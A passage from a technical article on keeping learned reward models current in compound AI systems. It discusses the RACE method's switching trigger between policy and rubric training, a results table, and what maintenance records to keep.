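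The policy writes eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing from a prompt if all eight score the same. RACE therefore tracks the share of prompts on which the scores are high and nearly equal, and switches to training the rubric writer when a moving average of that share passes a threshold, initially 40%. It switches back when the rubric writer stops improving. Equal scores can also mean that the responses themselves are alike, which a better rubric can't fix, so RACE measures how varied each set of responses is and trains the rubric writer only on the varied sets.

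| Method | Average on eight policy benchmarks | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, switching on a trigger | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Same method, switching every 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Same method, phases of random length | 71.4 | 45.3 |

RACE also made fewer rubric updates: 200 by the time it had made 500 policy updates, compared with 500 for EvoLM, an earlier method that switches every 50 steps. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because RACE adjusts its thresholds towards policy phases of 25 steps and rubric phases of 12, so its phases were also shorter and balanced differently. A fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would have been a fairer comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. When they set the targets to 10 and 5 steps, the policy average fell to 71.4, so phase length matters even with a trigger. They tested only one family of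 models.

RACE's trigger responds to scores that no longer differ, but a reward model can also fail by ranking responses in the wrong order. After the retriever changes, the rewriter's LRF scores the terse query and the full sentence as far apart as before but in the wrong order, so the trigger would not fire. RACE's rubric training would not correct the order either, because it rewards rubrics for widening the gap between the responses that the old rubric scored highest and lowest.

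In a compound system, the best trigger for an update is usually a change to the system, since the developer knows when someone has replaced a retriever or edited a prompt. Fixed intervals are useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a gradual shift in users' questions. A developer could update the affected LRFs after every known change and test all the LRFs once a month.

### What to record

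Liu and colleagues list long-term maintenance among the costs of deploying reward models, and much of that work depends on knowing how each version came about. A record for the rewriter's LRF might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration that produced the training pairs | Rewriter prompt 4, keyword retriever, k = 5, answering model and prompt 2 |
| Global reward | Exact match with the reference answer |
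| Labels | 8 rollouts per query |
| Training history | Full training in March, two small updates since |
| Last test | 71% of 220 pairs, at k = 10 |
| Scores on 50 reference queries | Average 0.6, standard deviation 1.1 |

The developer compares the first entry with the current system. A difference downstream of the rewriter suggests target shift, and a difference in the rewriter suggests input shift. The test result should be recorded with the configuration used for the test, because an accuracy measured at k = 10 may not hold at k = 25. Each stored preference pair should include the same information, or the developer can't identify the pairs whose labels a later change has made false. The record also shows which LRF version to restore if someone restores an old retriever.

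Model names in the record should include a version. Wu and colleagues' list of models for their medical system includes a date for "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022" but not for "gpt-4o". A developer who had recorded only "gpt-4o" could not tell whether the provider had since changed which version that name refers to.
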